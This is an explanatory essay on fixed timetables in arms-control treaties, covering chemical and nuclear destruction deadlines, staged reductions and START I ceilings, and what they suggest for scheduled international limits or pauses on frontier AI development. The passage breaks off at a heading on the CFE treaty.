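# Fixed timetables in arms-control and restraint agreements, and what they imply for scheduled limits on frontier AI

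## What a fixed timetable is and why parties agree to one

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy the ones they hold. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and became binding on 29 April 1997 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *CWC Text Excerpts*). *Article IV*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, sets the timetable. Each member with chemical weapons had to start destroying them within two years of the treaty becoming binding on it, and finish within ten years of the treaty's own start, by 29 April 2007. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, more than sixteen years after that deadline. OPCW (2023) announced that its inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes.

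The convention is a restraint agreement, in which parties give up, cap or delay something they could otherwise build, keep or use. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control as agreements between states to control the research, production, fielding or use of particular weapons. Restraint agreements are a wider category, since they may also cover an industrial chemical or a kind of computer program, and their parties may be companies. Some restraint agreements ban something from the first day. Others have a fixed timetable, a set of calendar dates agreed in advance by which the parties must reach stated amounts of restraint. Each date and its amount make up one stage of the timetable.

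A timetable also needs a start date and a starting quantity. Most treaty deadlines run from entry into force, the day the treaty becomes binding, rather than from signature. For the chemical weapons treaty, the two were more than four years apart. The starting quantity comes from the baseline declaration, in which a party states what it holds and where. Inspectors measure later cuts against this declaration, which members of the chemical weapons treaty had thirty days to make. The OPCW's 2023 announcement covered only declared stockpiles, so any weapon that a government had left out of its declaration was not counted.

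### The commitment problem

Two rivals may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still fail to achieve it, because each may fear that once it gives something up, the other will cheat or delay. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot bind itself now to do something it will later have reason not to do.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they catch the stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others lose the stag. Every hunter prefers that they all cooperate, but one who doubts the others will chase the rabbit. Jervis argued that cooperation is harder between states because no authority enforces agreements and leaders cannot bind their successors. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Jervis also discusses, each side does best by cheating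 while the other complies, so each has the hope of gain as well as the fear of loss as a reason to cheat.

Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum set out what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it recommended building. It left out the case in which neither did.

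Numbers make the structure easier to see. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that could both pause the development of advanced AI. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control when neither side has an edge. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. If both pause, then, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same arithmetic fills in the other cells, which show the payoff to the country choosing a row:

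| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Advancing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, at 3.2 against 2.5 or 1.0 against 0.6. So both advance and each gets 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 if both had held back. Gan chose these figures for illustration, and no evidence establishes the values of survival and control. The argument depends on the order of the four payoffs, so a reader who doubts that order, for example because they think a country gains little from being ahead for a few months, has good reason to doubt the conclusion.

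A promise to pause does not change the payoffs in the table, but a chance of getting caught does. In Gan's model, a country that cheats and is found out in time falls back to a payoff of 1.0, because its rival starts developing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, since its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly 2.5. Even with monitoring, restraint is not certain. A country that expects its rival to advance regardless still does best to advance, and Gan notes that mutual racing remains a stable outcome.

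*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard explanation of why parties don't simply tell each other what they intend. If a government could change a rival's behaviour with an announcement that carried no risk, every government would announce whatever got it the best treatment, and the rival would learn nothing. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Announcements are more credible when governments would suffer for breaking them, and one of the consequences Fearon lists is the political damage leaders suffer at home when a public announcement proves false. Fearon was writing about threats to fight, but a public promise to disarm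 by a named day seems to work in the same way, because the public knows when to check whether it has been kept.

### What a date adds and what it costs

A date leaves the temptation to cheat where it was. What it changes is the business of carrying an agreement out.

If two governments agree to destroy their stocks in four equal parts but set no dates, they must negotiate before each part over who moves and when, and each negotiation is a chance to reopen the whole bargain. With dates, the next part falls due unless the parties agree otherwise. Small dated parts can also reduce the fear of being exploited, which Jervis took to be the strongest force in the security dilemma. He argued that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. If a government destroys a tenth of its stock by an early date and its rival destroys nothing, it finds this out while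 it still has nine-tenths of its stock.

Dates also let governments budget. Members of the chemical weapons treaty pay for their own destruction work and for the OPCW's checks on it, according to *Information About the Convention* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's verification annex, as published by the OPCW, requires each member to submit plans that cover the types and quantities of weapons, staff training, safety and emissions standards, and cost estimates. A ministry cannot estimate the cost of such a programme without knowing how fast the work must go, which depends on the deadline.

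A fixed timetable also gives a public measure of delay. The annex that the OPCW publishes also requires each member to file, for its former chemical weapons factories, an annual plan of the capacity it will destroy and, within 90 days of the end of each year of destruction, a report of the capacity it did destroy. Anyone who holds both documents can calculate the shortfall. Without a deadline, a slow party could always say that the work is going forward. This measure of delay may matter more than whether the agreement is legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre review more than a century of arms control and conclude that legal status has made little difference to success. States mostly complied because they feared that rivals would answer a violation in kind, and formal agreements helped by making clear what was expected of each side.

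The drawback of a fixed date is that negotiators choose it before they know the facts. The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty settled on a ten-year deadline for destruction in 1992, before any member had filed a baseline declaration under it. The negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons left the deadline for destruction to the first meeting of the treaty's members. IFSH's *New Publication*, a notice from a peace research institute in Hamburg about an article by Moritz Kütt and Zia Mian, describes the technical matters that the members would have to consider before setting a deadline, such as what dismantling a warhead involves. Postponing the choice did little harm, since no state with nuclear weapons has signed.

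Early choices become outdated fastest when the technology moves quickly. Gan gives an example from the model of an AI pause. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need twelve months of secret work to catch up, so a rule requiring inspectors to detect cheating within a year looks adequate. But both countries keep installing computers while they comply, and a secret project that starts a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months. Inspectors who uncovered it after ten months would have met the agreed standard, but the cheating country would already have overtaken its rival.

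### Dates or conditions

The alternative to a date is a condition-based step, which falls due when a stated event or finding occurs. Parties might agree, for example, to loosen a limit once an expert panel confirms that a given danger has passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares several ways of deciding when an international limit on AI should loosen, and grades each by judgement as low, medium or high. Finke grades a fixed time limit high for verifiability, since nobody disputes the date, and high for precedent, but low for accuracy, meaning whether the limit loosens when the risk has in fact fallen. A condition tied to progress in safety research and in society's readiness gets a high grade for accuracy, medium for verifiability and low for precedent.

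Finke's grades concern the end of a restraint, but the trade-off probably applies to the steps within one too. A condition tracks the facts better than a date does if the parties can agree on the facts, but often they can't. A government may reject the experts' finding because it ranks the risks differently or is more cautious than they are. Interested parties can also manipulate the condition. Finke expects companies to work to satisfy its wording whatever its purpose, and notes that if a limit were to loosen after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Dates can be exploited too, since a company that expects a limit to lapse on a known day can spend the time before it preparing to race.

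A fixed date is better than conditions if the parties fear a dispute over whether a step is due more than they fear the step coming at the wrong time. Rivals who trust each other very little have reason to prefer the date. Finke recommends combining the two, with a fixed five-year term during which a new organisation drafts the conditions for what comes next.

### The question reaches AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on very large amounts of data, and training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute cap limits the training compute allowed for one model. Proposals differ widely on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four set a level above which training would be forbidden, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷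 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Finke points out that a cap would slow progress without stopping it, because better data and better algorithms would keep improving models of the permitted size. Pacing is the broader idea of deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier AI becomes more capable, without stopping it.

In 2026 people inside the industry began to ask for ways to do this. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In late July employees of competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and the chief executive of Anthropic. The signatories described a commitment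 problem in which every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

The statement proposes no cap and no dates, so it requests less than some of the headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that it did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

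OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. He still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable.

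Some researchers have gone as far as calendar dates. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Three years on a calendar are only the outline of a timetable. Judging by older agreements, one that governments could carry out has these working parts:

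1. a final date, and some reason for choosing that date over another;
2. stages that divide the work between the first day and the last;
3. a day on which the clock starts, which one side may hold back until the other has acted;
4. a way to verify each stage against the baseline declaration;
5. the money and technical means to finish on time, which even willing parties can lack;
6. a rule for what follows a missed date, such as formal permission to finish later;
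7. an end date for the restraint itself, unless it is permanent.

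## How the final date is chosen

Negotiators can work out how long a job will take and set the date to match, or they can pick a year for political reasons and argue for it. In the first method, they divide the stockpile by the rate at which a party can destroy it, then add the time needed to build plants and arrange verification. A country that has 1,000 weapons and can dismantle 200 a year needs five years, or seven if it must first spend two years building a plant. In the second method, the year depends on what an audience will find acceptable or inspiring. Governments and researchers have tried both methods on nuclear weapons.

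### Stock divided by rate

Kütt and Mian (2019), in *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction*, did the capacity calculation for the nuclear ban treaty, whose negotiators had left the first meeting of members to set the deadline. They first estimated a worldwide dismantlement rate. Nuclear-armed states built more than 125,000 warheads between 1945 and 2013 and had about 17,200 left in 2013. Allowing for those exploded in tests, they must have dismantled more than 100,000 in about seventy years, or over 1,400 a year. At that rate, dismantling the 13,890 warheads remaining in May 2019 would take about ten years.

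A world average is a poor guide to any one country, since governments are unlikely to send their warheads to a rival's factory. Kütt and Mian therefore assessed each arsenal separately. The United States publishes the most data. It had 6,185 warheads in early 2019, including 2,385 already waiting for dismantlement, so a ten-year deadline would require dismantling about 620 a year. Its main plant, Pantex, dismantled more than 1,500 a year in the early 1990s but averaged only about 300 a year between 1999 and 2017. At the lower rate, the work would take about twenty years. But Pantex was also assembling and maintaining warheads in that period, and it handled nearly 750 a year in total. A state that joined the ban treaty would have to stop assembling and modernising warheads, which would free workers and workshops for dismantlement.

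They also estimated the American figure from the time it takes to dismantle each type of warhead. Some bombs need one and a half eight-hour shifts, and the W87 missile warhead needs five. Multiplying each type's time by its number gives about 20,800 shifts for the whole arsenal. Dismantling one warhead at a time, one shift a day and five days a week, would take eighty years. Working on nine at once would take a little under nine years, and working on four would take twenty. Nine is well within the capacity of Pantex, which has 60 work bays and 13 reinforced cells and ran up to three shifts a day in the 1990s.

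For Russia the public evidence is thinner. Estimates for the early 1990s run from 1,000 to 3,000 warheads a year. By 2007 the estimate had dropped to 400 or 500, after Russia closed two of its four plants. For the other seven countries Kütt and Mian had to rely on rough history or on assumption:

| Country | Warheads in 2019 | Basis of the estimate | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,185 | Nine warheads in parallel, or four | Just under 9, or 20 |
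| Russia | 6,490 | 650 a year, when the two remaining plants could perhaps do 1,000 | 10 or fewer |
| Britain | 215 | Over 160 dismantled per decade, plus capacity freed from other work | About 10 |
| France | 300 | About 200 dismantled per decade | 15, or 10 with freed capacity |
| China | 290 | Every warhead as slow as the slowest American type | About 10 |
| India, Pakistan | 140–150 each | Same assumption as for China | About 5 |
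| Israel | 80 | Same assumption | Just over 2.5 |
| North Korea | 25–30 | Same assumption | Similar to Israel |

Kütt and Mian's ten-year estimate for China depends on the assumption that it dismantles one warhead at a time. They gave each warhead nine shifts, the time that the American B53 bomb needed. A second team would halve the estimate.

The answer also depends on what counts as destroyed. The United States considers a warhead to no longer exist once workers separate its plutonium core from the explosive around it, and by 2014 it had more than 14,000 such cores in storage. Kütt and Mian set a stricter test, which also requires workers to alter the parts so that nobody could reuse them without remanufacturing them. Flattening the cores in a press would meet this test, and workers can do it alongside dismantlement without adding much time. Getting rid of the plutonium itself is much slower.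 In 2019, after more than ten years, the United States gave up on a factory meant to turn 34 tons of it into reactor fuel. If the treaty's members had counted a warhead as destroyed only when its plutonium was gone, ten years would probably have been far too short.

Building plants adds little time to the calculation, because every nuclear-armed state already has somewhere to take warheads apart. The calculation should also include time for verification, but Kütt and Mian give no figure for it. According to *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*, a review of states' behavior in 2022 by the watchdog Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the treaty's members will probably need many years to agree on how to verify disarmament. A state that joined before they agreed could use up part of its ten years waiting for inspectors to settle their methods.

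The calculation gives the speed a country could reach if it wanted to, but actual speeds are much lower. The Ban Monitor estimates that in 2022 the United States dismantled 184 warheads and Russia about 100. At those rates, dismantling their 2019 stocks would take the United States about 34 years and Russia about 65.

### Ten years, and five more

The ban treaty's members met for the first time in Vienna from 21 to 23 June 2022. Gibbons and Herzog (2022) recount in *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty* that South Africa, the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, had held consultations on the deadline and brought a working paper. In a speech to the meeting, *Deadlines for nuclear-armed states and nuclear hosting states*, Moritz Kütt updated the arithmetic to 13,000 warheads dismantled at nearly 1,500 a year, which would take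 less than a decade, and recommended a deadline of ten years. He also warned that no country has more than two places to dismantle warheads, so one serious accident could upset the whole schedule and a state might need an extension, meaning formal permission to finish late.

On the second day, the members agreed on a "maximum upper limit of 10 years", with an extension of up to five, according to the United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022). A state that asks for more time must explain what went wrong, submit a revised plan and request no more years than it strictly needs. Kütt and Mian had suggested an extension of up to ten years. The decision doesn't explain why the extension is shorter, though the chemical weapons treaty also allows ten years plus five. The shorter extension matters for the largest arsenals. Under the American shift figures, the United States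 would miss even the extended deadline if it took apart four warheads at a time, and would have to work on at least six.

The members set a separate deadline of 90 days for countries that host another state's nuclear weapons. The Ban Monitor had advised a maximum of about three years in *Setting the deadline for nuclear weapon destruction under the TPNW*. Kütt and Mian then looked at six past withdrawals, including those from Cuba, South Korea and Greece, and found that each had taken less than 90 days.

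None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the Vienna meeting, even as an observer. The members who chose the deadline will never have to meet it, and nobody with inside knowledge of the plants was there to correct the estimates.

### Abolition by a round year

On 15 January 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. His plan had three stages, according to the specialist blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026). By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range arsenals, remove medium-range missiles from Europe and stop testing. The other nuclear powers would join between 1990 and 1995, and the last weapons would be eliminated by 2000.

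Nothing in those stages suggests that anyone worked out the date from dismantlement rates. The world's stock peaked that year at more than 65,000 warheads. Destroying them in fourteen years would have meant dismantling about 4,600 a year, more than three times the historical average. *A World Without Nuclear Weapons by Year 2000* (Gorbachev, 1986) opened with the coming Communist Party congress, which was to guide Soviet development up to the next millennium, so the year 2000 probably fitted a planning horizon the party already had.

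Ronald Reagan first responded by asking, "Why wait until the end of the century for a world without nuclear weapons?", according to George Shultz, then the secretary of state. Many others in the administration were deeply sceptical. The plan also called for the United States to give up its planned weapons in space (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Propose Ban on A-Arms*). In his public reply, Reagan welcomed the proposal and promised to study it with allies (Reagan Library, 1986).

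No treaty adopted the date, but several parts of the plan were carried out. The two governments agreed in 1987 to eliminate their medium-range missiles and in 1991 to cut long-range ones, and a treaty banning nuclear tests followed in 1996. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces concludes that being bold is worthwhile. The plan may deserve less credit than this suggests, because it included measures that had already been proposed. Reagan pointed out in his reply that he had proposed in 1981 to eliminate the longer-range intermediate missiles.

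Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, followed on 9 June 1988 with a plan presented to the UN General Assembly. It called for a binding commitment by all nations to eliminate nuclear weapons in stages by 2010. Spreading the work over 22 years would have lowered the required dismantlement rate to about 3,000 warheads a year, starting from the 1986 peak stockpile. That is within the range of estimates for how many the United States and Russia together dismantled each year in the early 1990s, so the 2010 date was ambitious but not absurd in terms of factory capacity.

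Few people in Delhi expected the plan to be carried out. Some of Gandhi's closest foreign-policy aides told the Informal Group on RGAP 88 (2011), a panel the Indian government set up to revisit the plan, that they had not expected other governments to take it seriously. The panel also found that India did curiously little to promote it in the eighteen months before Gandhi left office. One likely reason for the plan's timing is that Pakistan had let it be known in 1987 how far its own bomb programme had come. On this reading, India was making a last appeal before it went nuclear itself, and Gandhi hinted as much in his speech. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, ten years into the period the plan covered, and Pakistan tested its own within three weeks.

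### "Artificial deadlines"

The demand for dates outlasted both plans, and was pursued mainly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament but sets no timetable. Scheinman explains in *Disarmament* that members expected progress as international conditions allowed, and that the states without weapons never accepted the division as permanent. At the treaty's five-yearly review conferences, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, has pressed for a "time-bound framework", meaning dates by which the nuclear-weapon states must meet their disarmament commitments.

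Supporters of a timetable for nuclear disarmament came closest to getting one in May 2010. The first draft of the disarmament text agreed on the need to implement Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty within a time-bound framework. It also required the nuclear-weapon states to start consultations by 2011, and invited the UN Secretary-General to call a conference in 2014 on a roadmap for abolishing nuclear weapons within a specified time. Acheson (2010), in *Potential approaches toward building consensus for looking at a framework for consideration*, reported that the French ambassador asked the conference to delete the paragraph on a framework. He said that "artificial deadlines" had never worked in nuclear disarmament, and that setting dates and then missing them would weaken the whole treaty. The United States and Russia supported him.

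Indonesia replied that states had given up the option of nuclear weapons on the understanding that the nuclear powers would one day disarm. Algeria said that timelines were a tool for measuring progress, which Article VI lacked. South Africa warned that countries without the weapons were becoming desperate. Canada, which is not in the movement, looked for a compromise between rigid dates and no dates. Acheson added that the treaty already sets deadlines for states without nuclear weapons, which must conclude inspection agreements within a fixed period.

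The chair then removed nearly every date from the draft. The final document says only that the last phase of disarmament should have a legal framework, which "a majority of States parties believe should include specified timelines". Two procedural dates remained, 2014 for the nuclear-weapon states to report and 2015 for the conference to take stock. Non-aligned countries retaliated by blocking stricter inspection rules, according to the Informal Group on RGAP 88. *Timelines, then and now* (Acheson, 2015) reports that the non-aligned countries asked for timelines again in 2015 and the nuclear-armed states again refused.

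France was right that a missed deadline can damage an agreement. But it was also one of the five governments whose conduct would decide whether the dates were met, so its prediction of failure partly reflected its own intentions. Its objection also does not address Algeria's point about measuring progress.

### Whether a deadline can pull

Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security research institute in Washington, argued in 2017 that deadlines are effective when a goal is within reach and outside pressure can help achieve it. As negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty began, he advised its supporters not to set a date for abolition. He expected that missing such a date would leave their followers despondent or angry and weaken the norm against the weapons.

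Krepon's example of a deadline that worked is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear test explosions. In 1995 the NPT's members had to decide whether to extend the NPT indefinitely or for fixed periods. Many non-aligned states preferred fixed periods, which would have let them revisit disarmament regularly. The conference chose indefinite extension, along with a set of promises that included completing the test-ban treaty by 1996. The negotiators kept that promise, and the United States signed the treaty on 24 September 1996. By Krepon's account, the talks were already close to completion when the promise was made, and the Clinton administration pushed them through despite the reluctance of other nuclear-armed states. Those states retaliated by insisting on conditions for entry into force so demanding that the treaty has never become binding.

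The 1995 NPT conference also called for a treaty to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, but named no year. In 2000 the NPT's members added a time limit, saying that negotiators should aim to finish within five years. The limit made no visible difference, and by 2017 the talks had not started. For years China and Russia would negotiate only if there were also talks on weapons in space, and later Pakistan blocked the talks.

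Both cases fit Krepon's rule, but two cases cannot show that nearness was what mattered. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could withhold the permanent extension of the NPT, which the nuclear powers badly wanted. By 2000 they had granted it and had nothing as valuable to bargain with. The test-ban deadline was also easier to meet, because it required diplomats to finish a text, while an abolition deadline requires governments to destroy weapons they believe protect them. Krepon's rule is easy to apply in hindsight, when everyone knows which goals were near. One sign of nearness that negotiators can check beforehand is whether talks are already under way, as they were for the test ban in 1995.

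The ban treaty's members did set a deadline, but one that avoids part of Krepon's objection. The ten-year limit applies to each nuclear-armed state that joins, so there is no single calendar year that could be missed. For the same reason, the deadline puts no pressure on a state that stays out.

### Why no nuclear-armed state is bound

Gorbachev and Gandhi proposed dates, but no government accepted them as obligations. The NPT requires its five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue negotiations, but sets no timetable. The United States has also distinguished the treaty from promises made at its review conferences. According to Scheinman, an American official told a preparatory meeting in 2003 that members should not confuse political consensus with legally binding obligations. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

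The ban treaty has a real deadline, but it binds only the states that join it. By December 2026 it had 75 members, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported.

They object to more than the number of years. *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026) describes an American position, shared by Republicans and Democrats, that reductions should accompany improvements in international security. Disarmament then depends on a condition that nobody has defined, so no one can say when it is due. The Ban Monitor regards this as a refusal to commit to disarmament at all. It also points out that the ban treaty does not require a nuclear-armed state to disarm alone, since the United States and Russia could join with an arrangement for mutual elimination.

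New START, the last treaty restricting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. According to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), this left their strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

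## How a reduction is divided into stages

Once negotiators have set a final date, they must decide how much of the reduction is due before it. They can make the whole cut due on the last day, as the United States and Russia agreed to do in 2002. Most prefer to split it into stages, because a government that gives up a little at a time can stop if its rival doesn't follow. Economists have worked out how large a stage can be before a party would do better by cheating.

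### Why small cuts can hold when one large cut fails

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the idea with an example about charity. Two people each promise the Red Cross a million dollars, provided that the other pays too. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to go first. If they split the money into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and if one stops, the other will too.

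Dividing a reduction into stages lets each party withhold later cuts if the other cheats. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) credits Schelling as perhaps the first to make this point, and models it formally for steps that nobody can undo. Disarmament is one of its examples, since a government may find it hard to rebuild a complex weapon after destroying it. In the model, a party that has been cheated cannot take back the cuts it has already made and can only refuse to make more. Each party therefore keeps to the plan to secure the rival's later cuts, an incentive that is missing when all the cuts are due at once.

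In simplified form, a party keeps to stage k if

G × s(k) ≤ V(k)

Here s(k) is the size of stage k, G is what the party gains for each unit it holds back, and V(k) is what it loses if the agreement collapses at that stage. Suppose a country has to destroy 100 missiles, gains 2 for each one it keeps, and would lose 60 if the agreement collapsed, or only 30 if it collapsed at the last stage.

| Cut | Gain from holding back | Loss if the agreement collapses | Does the country comply? |
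|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 200 | 60 | No |
| Each of the first three cuts of 25 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| A fourth and last cut of 25 | 50 | 30 | No |
| A last cut of 15 | 30 | 30 | Yes, just |

The last stage is the hardest because V falls as the cuts proceed. Much of what a party stands to lose is the rival's remaining cuts, and by the last stage there are none. The remaining V of 30 might be the value of continued inspections or of good relations on other matters. With these figures, the early stages can be as large as 30 but the last can be no larger than 15, so a plan of 30, 30, 25 and 15 would work but four equal cuts would not.

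If V fell to zero at the end, neither side would carry out even a tiny last stage. Both would foresee this, so they would have nothing to lose by skipping the stage before it either, and by the same reasoning they would not carry out any stage. G may also rise towards the end, since ten hidden warheads matter much more when the rival has none than when it has thousands. If G doubled to 4 while V was 30, the last stage could be no larger than 7.5.

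Lockwood and Thomas avoid the unravelling by giving their game no final period. Their full condition is

π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + …

where c is how far a party has disarmed, π is its payoff in one period (its own level comes first in the brackets and the rival's second), and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. The left side is what a party gets if it skips today's step and both sides then stop for good. The right side is what it gets if both carry on.

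In one of their examples, δ is 0.8 and both parties would be best off at a level of 1. The fastest plan that satisfies the condition starts with a step of 0.4. Their formula then gives steps of 0.1, about 0.056 and about 0.037. The total approaches 0.8 but never reaches it. Close to full disarmament, another joint step brings almost no shared benefit, but a party still gains by skipping its part.

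More patient parties get closer to 1. The result also depends on how the benefit changes from one joint step to the next. If each step is worth as much as the one before until the parties reach their target, sufficiently patient parties can get as close to the target as they like, while less patient ones make no cuts. Nobody can measure G, V or δ for a real government, so the model is a better guide to the pattern of a timetable (large cuts early, small ones late) than to the size of any stage.

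Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied partners who take turns paying for a shared project and cannot get their money back. Such partners may leave a worthwhile project unfinished. The outcome is efficient if they instead pledge money and pay only after the pledges cover the whole cost. For weapons, the nearest equivalent to a pledge would be for both sides to put missiles under international guard and destroy them only after both sides' missiles are there.

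### Agreement on stages, disagreement on order

The order of the stages matters as well as their size, because rivals seldom hold the same mix of weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to the US secretary of state proposed handing atomic materials and laboratories to an international authority step by step. According to Larkin's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios*, the facilities would have stayed on American soil during the transition, so that Washington could take them over if the plan broke down. The authority would first have taken control of raw materials, so other countries would probably have had to accept limits on their uranium before the Americans gave up their bombs.

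Fifteen years later the two superpowers agreed on rules for staging in the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), which John McCloy negotiated for the United States and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet Union. The goal was general and complete disarmament, which would leave states only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and for a UN peace force. The fourth principle called for an agreed sequence of stages, each with a time limit. Each new stage would begin only after a review found that the parties had carried out and verified the previous one, and that any new inspection arrangements were ready. Under the fifth principle, no state was to "gain military advantage" at any stage.

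The fourth principle set a deadline for finishing each stage but made the start of the next conditional, so a government that disputed whether its rival had finished could hold up everything that followed. The fifth gave no measure of advantage. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, knew how little the two sides had settled. He told the White House the day before publication that the text was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

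Both governments produced plans in the spring of 1962, and an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva considered them together in light of the 1961 principles. The Soviet draft treaty of 15 March called for destroying all means of delivering nuclear weapons and closing all foreign bases in the first stage.

The American outline of 18 April, published as the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), set reductions as percentages. In the first stage, lasting three years, each side would cut its major weapons by 30 per cent in every category, from long-range missiles to tanks. In the second, also lasting three years, each side would destroy half of what remained and start reducing its bases.

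Each government could claim that its order satisfied the fifth principle. Cutting every category by the same percentage leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged, which is a reasonable meaning of "no advantage". But it keeps the stronger side ahead, and in 1962 the United States had more long-range missiles and a ring of bases around the Soviet Union. Under the Soviet order, the Americans would have lost those missiles and bases first, while the Soviet army kept most of its tanks next to western Europe. More stages would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which weapons mattered most.

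The American outline had one device that resembles Admati and Perry's pledges. Its first stage consisted of three yearly steps. In the first part of each step, the parties would place the weapons due for reduction that year in depots supervised by a new International Disarmament Organization, and in the second part they would destroy or convert them. Each government could therefore have seen the other's contribution before permanently giving up its own.

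The plan set dates for removing the first 65 per cent of each side's weapons over six years. It set no date for the last stage, when the parties were to eliminate the remaining 35 per cent, the hardest part, "as promptly as possible within an agreed period of time". An American letter in the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962) shows that the United States had amended its rules for moving from one stage to the next by November 1962, but no treaty followed.

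### START I: ceilings on what each side may keep

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, covered only long-range nuclear forces. The narrower scope avoided the argument over tanks and missiles. The text in the US State Department's *START Treaty* set the same limits for both sides at three dates, counted from entry into force on 5 December 1994:

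| Deadline | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads counted on them |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months (December 1997) | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 60 months (December 1999) | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 84 months (December 2001) | 1,600 | 6,000 |

These limits governed what a party could keep, so a party already below a ceiling had no further cuts to make at that date. Each party could largely choose which missiles to give up, within smaller limits on some types, such as the heaviest missiles. A stage was permanent once reached, because each ceiling applied "thereafter".

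The second stage lowered the warhead ceiling by 1,200 and the third by 1,950, so the cuts grew towards the end, the reverse of the pattern in Lockwood and Thomas's example. The treaty's length may have helped make the larger late cuts workable. It had a 15-year term, as Nikolai Sokov notes in a history of the treaty, and all reductions were due within seven years. After the last cut, each side would still have had eight years of the other's ceilings and inspections to lose, so V at the last stage was well above zero.

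Both countries were within the final ceilings by 5 December 2001. The treaty remained in force after the Soviet Union broke up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which were left with long-range nuclear weapons, undertook to eliminate all of them within the same seven years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The schedule was probably easier to keep than its negotiators had feared in 1991. The Cold War was over and Russia was short of money, so G, the gain from keeping an extra missile, had fallen on both sides.

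### The CFE treaty: shares of what each side must destroy

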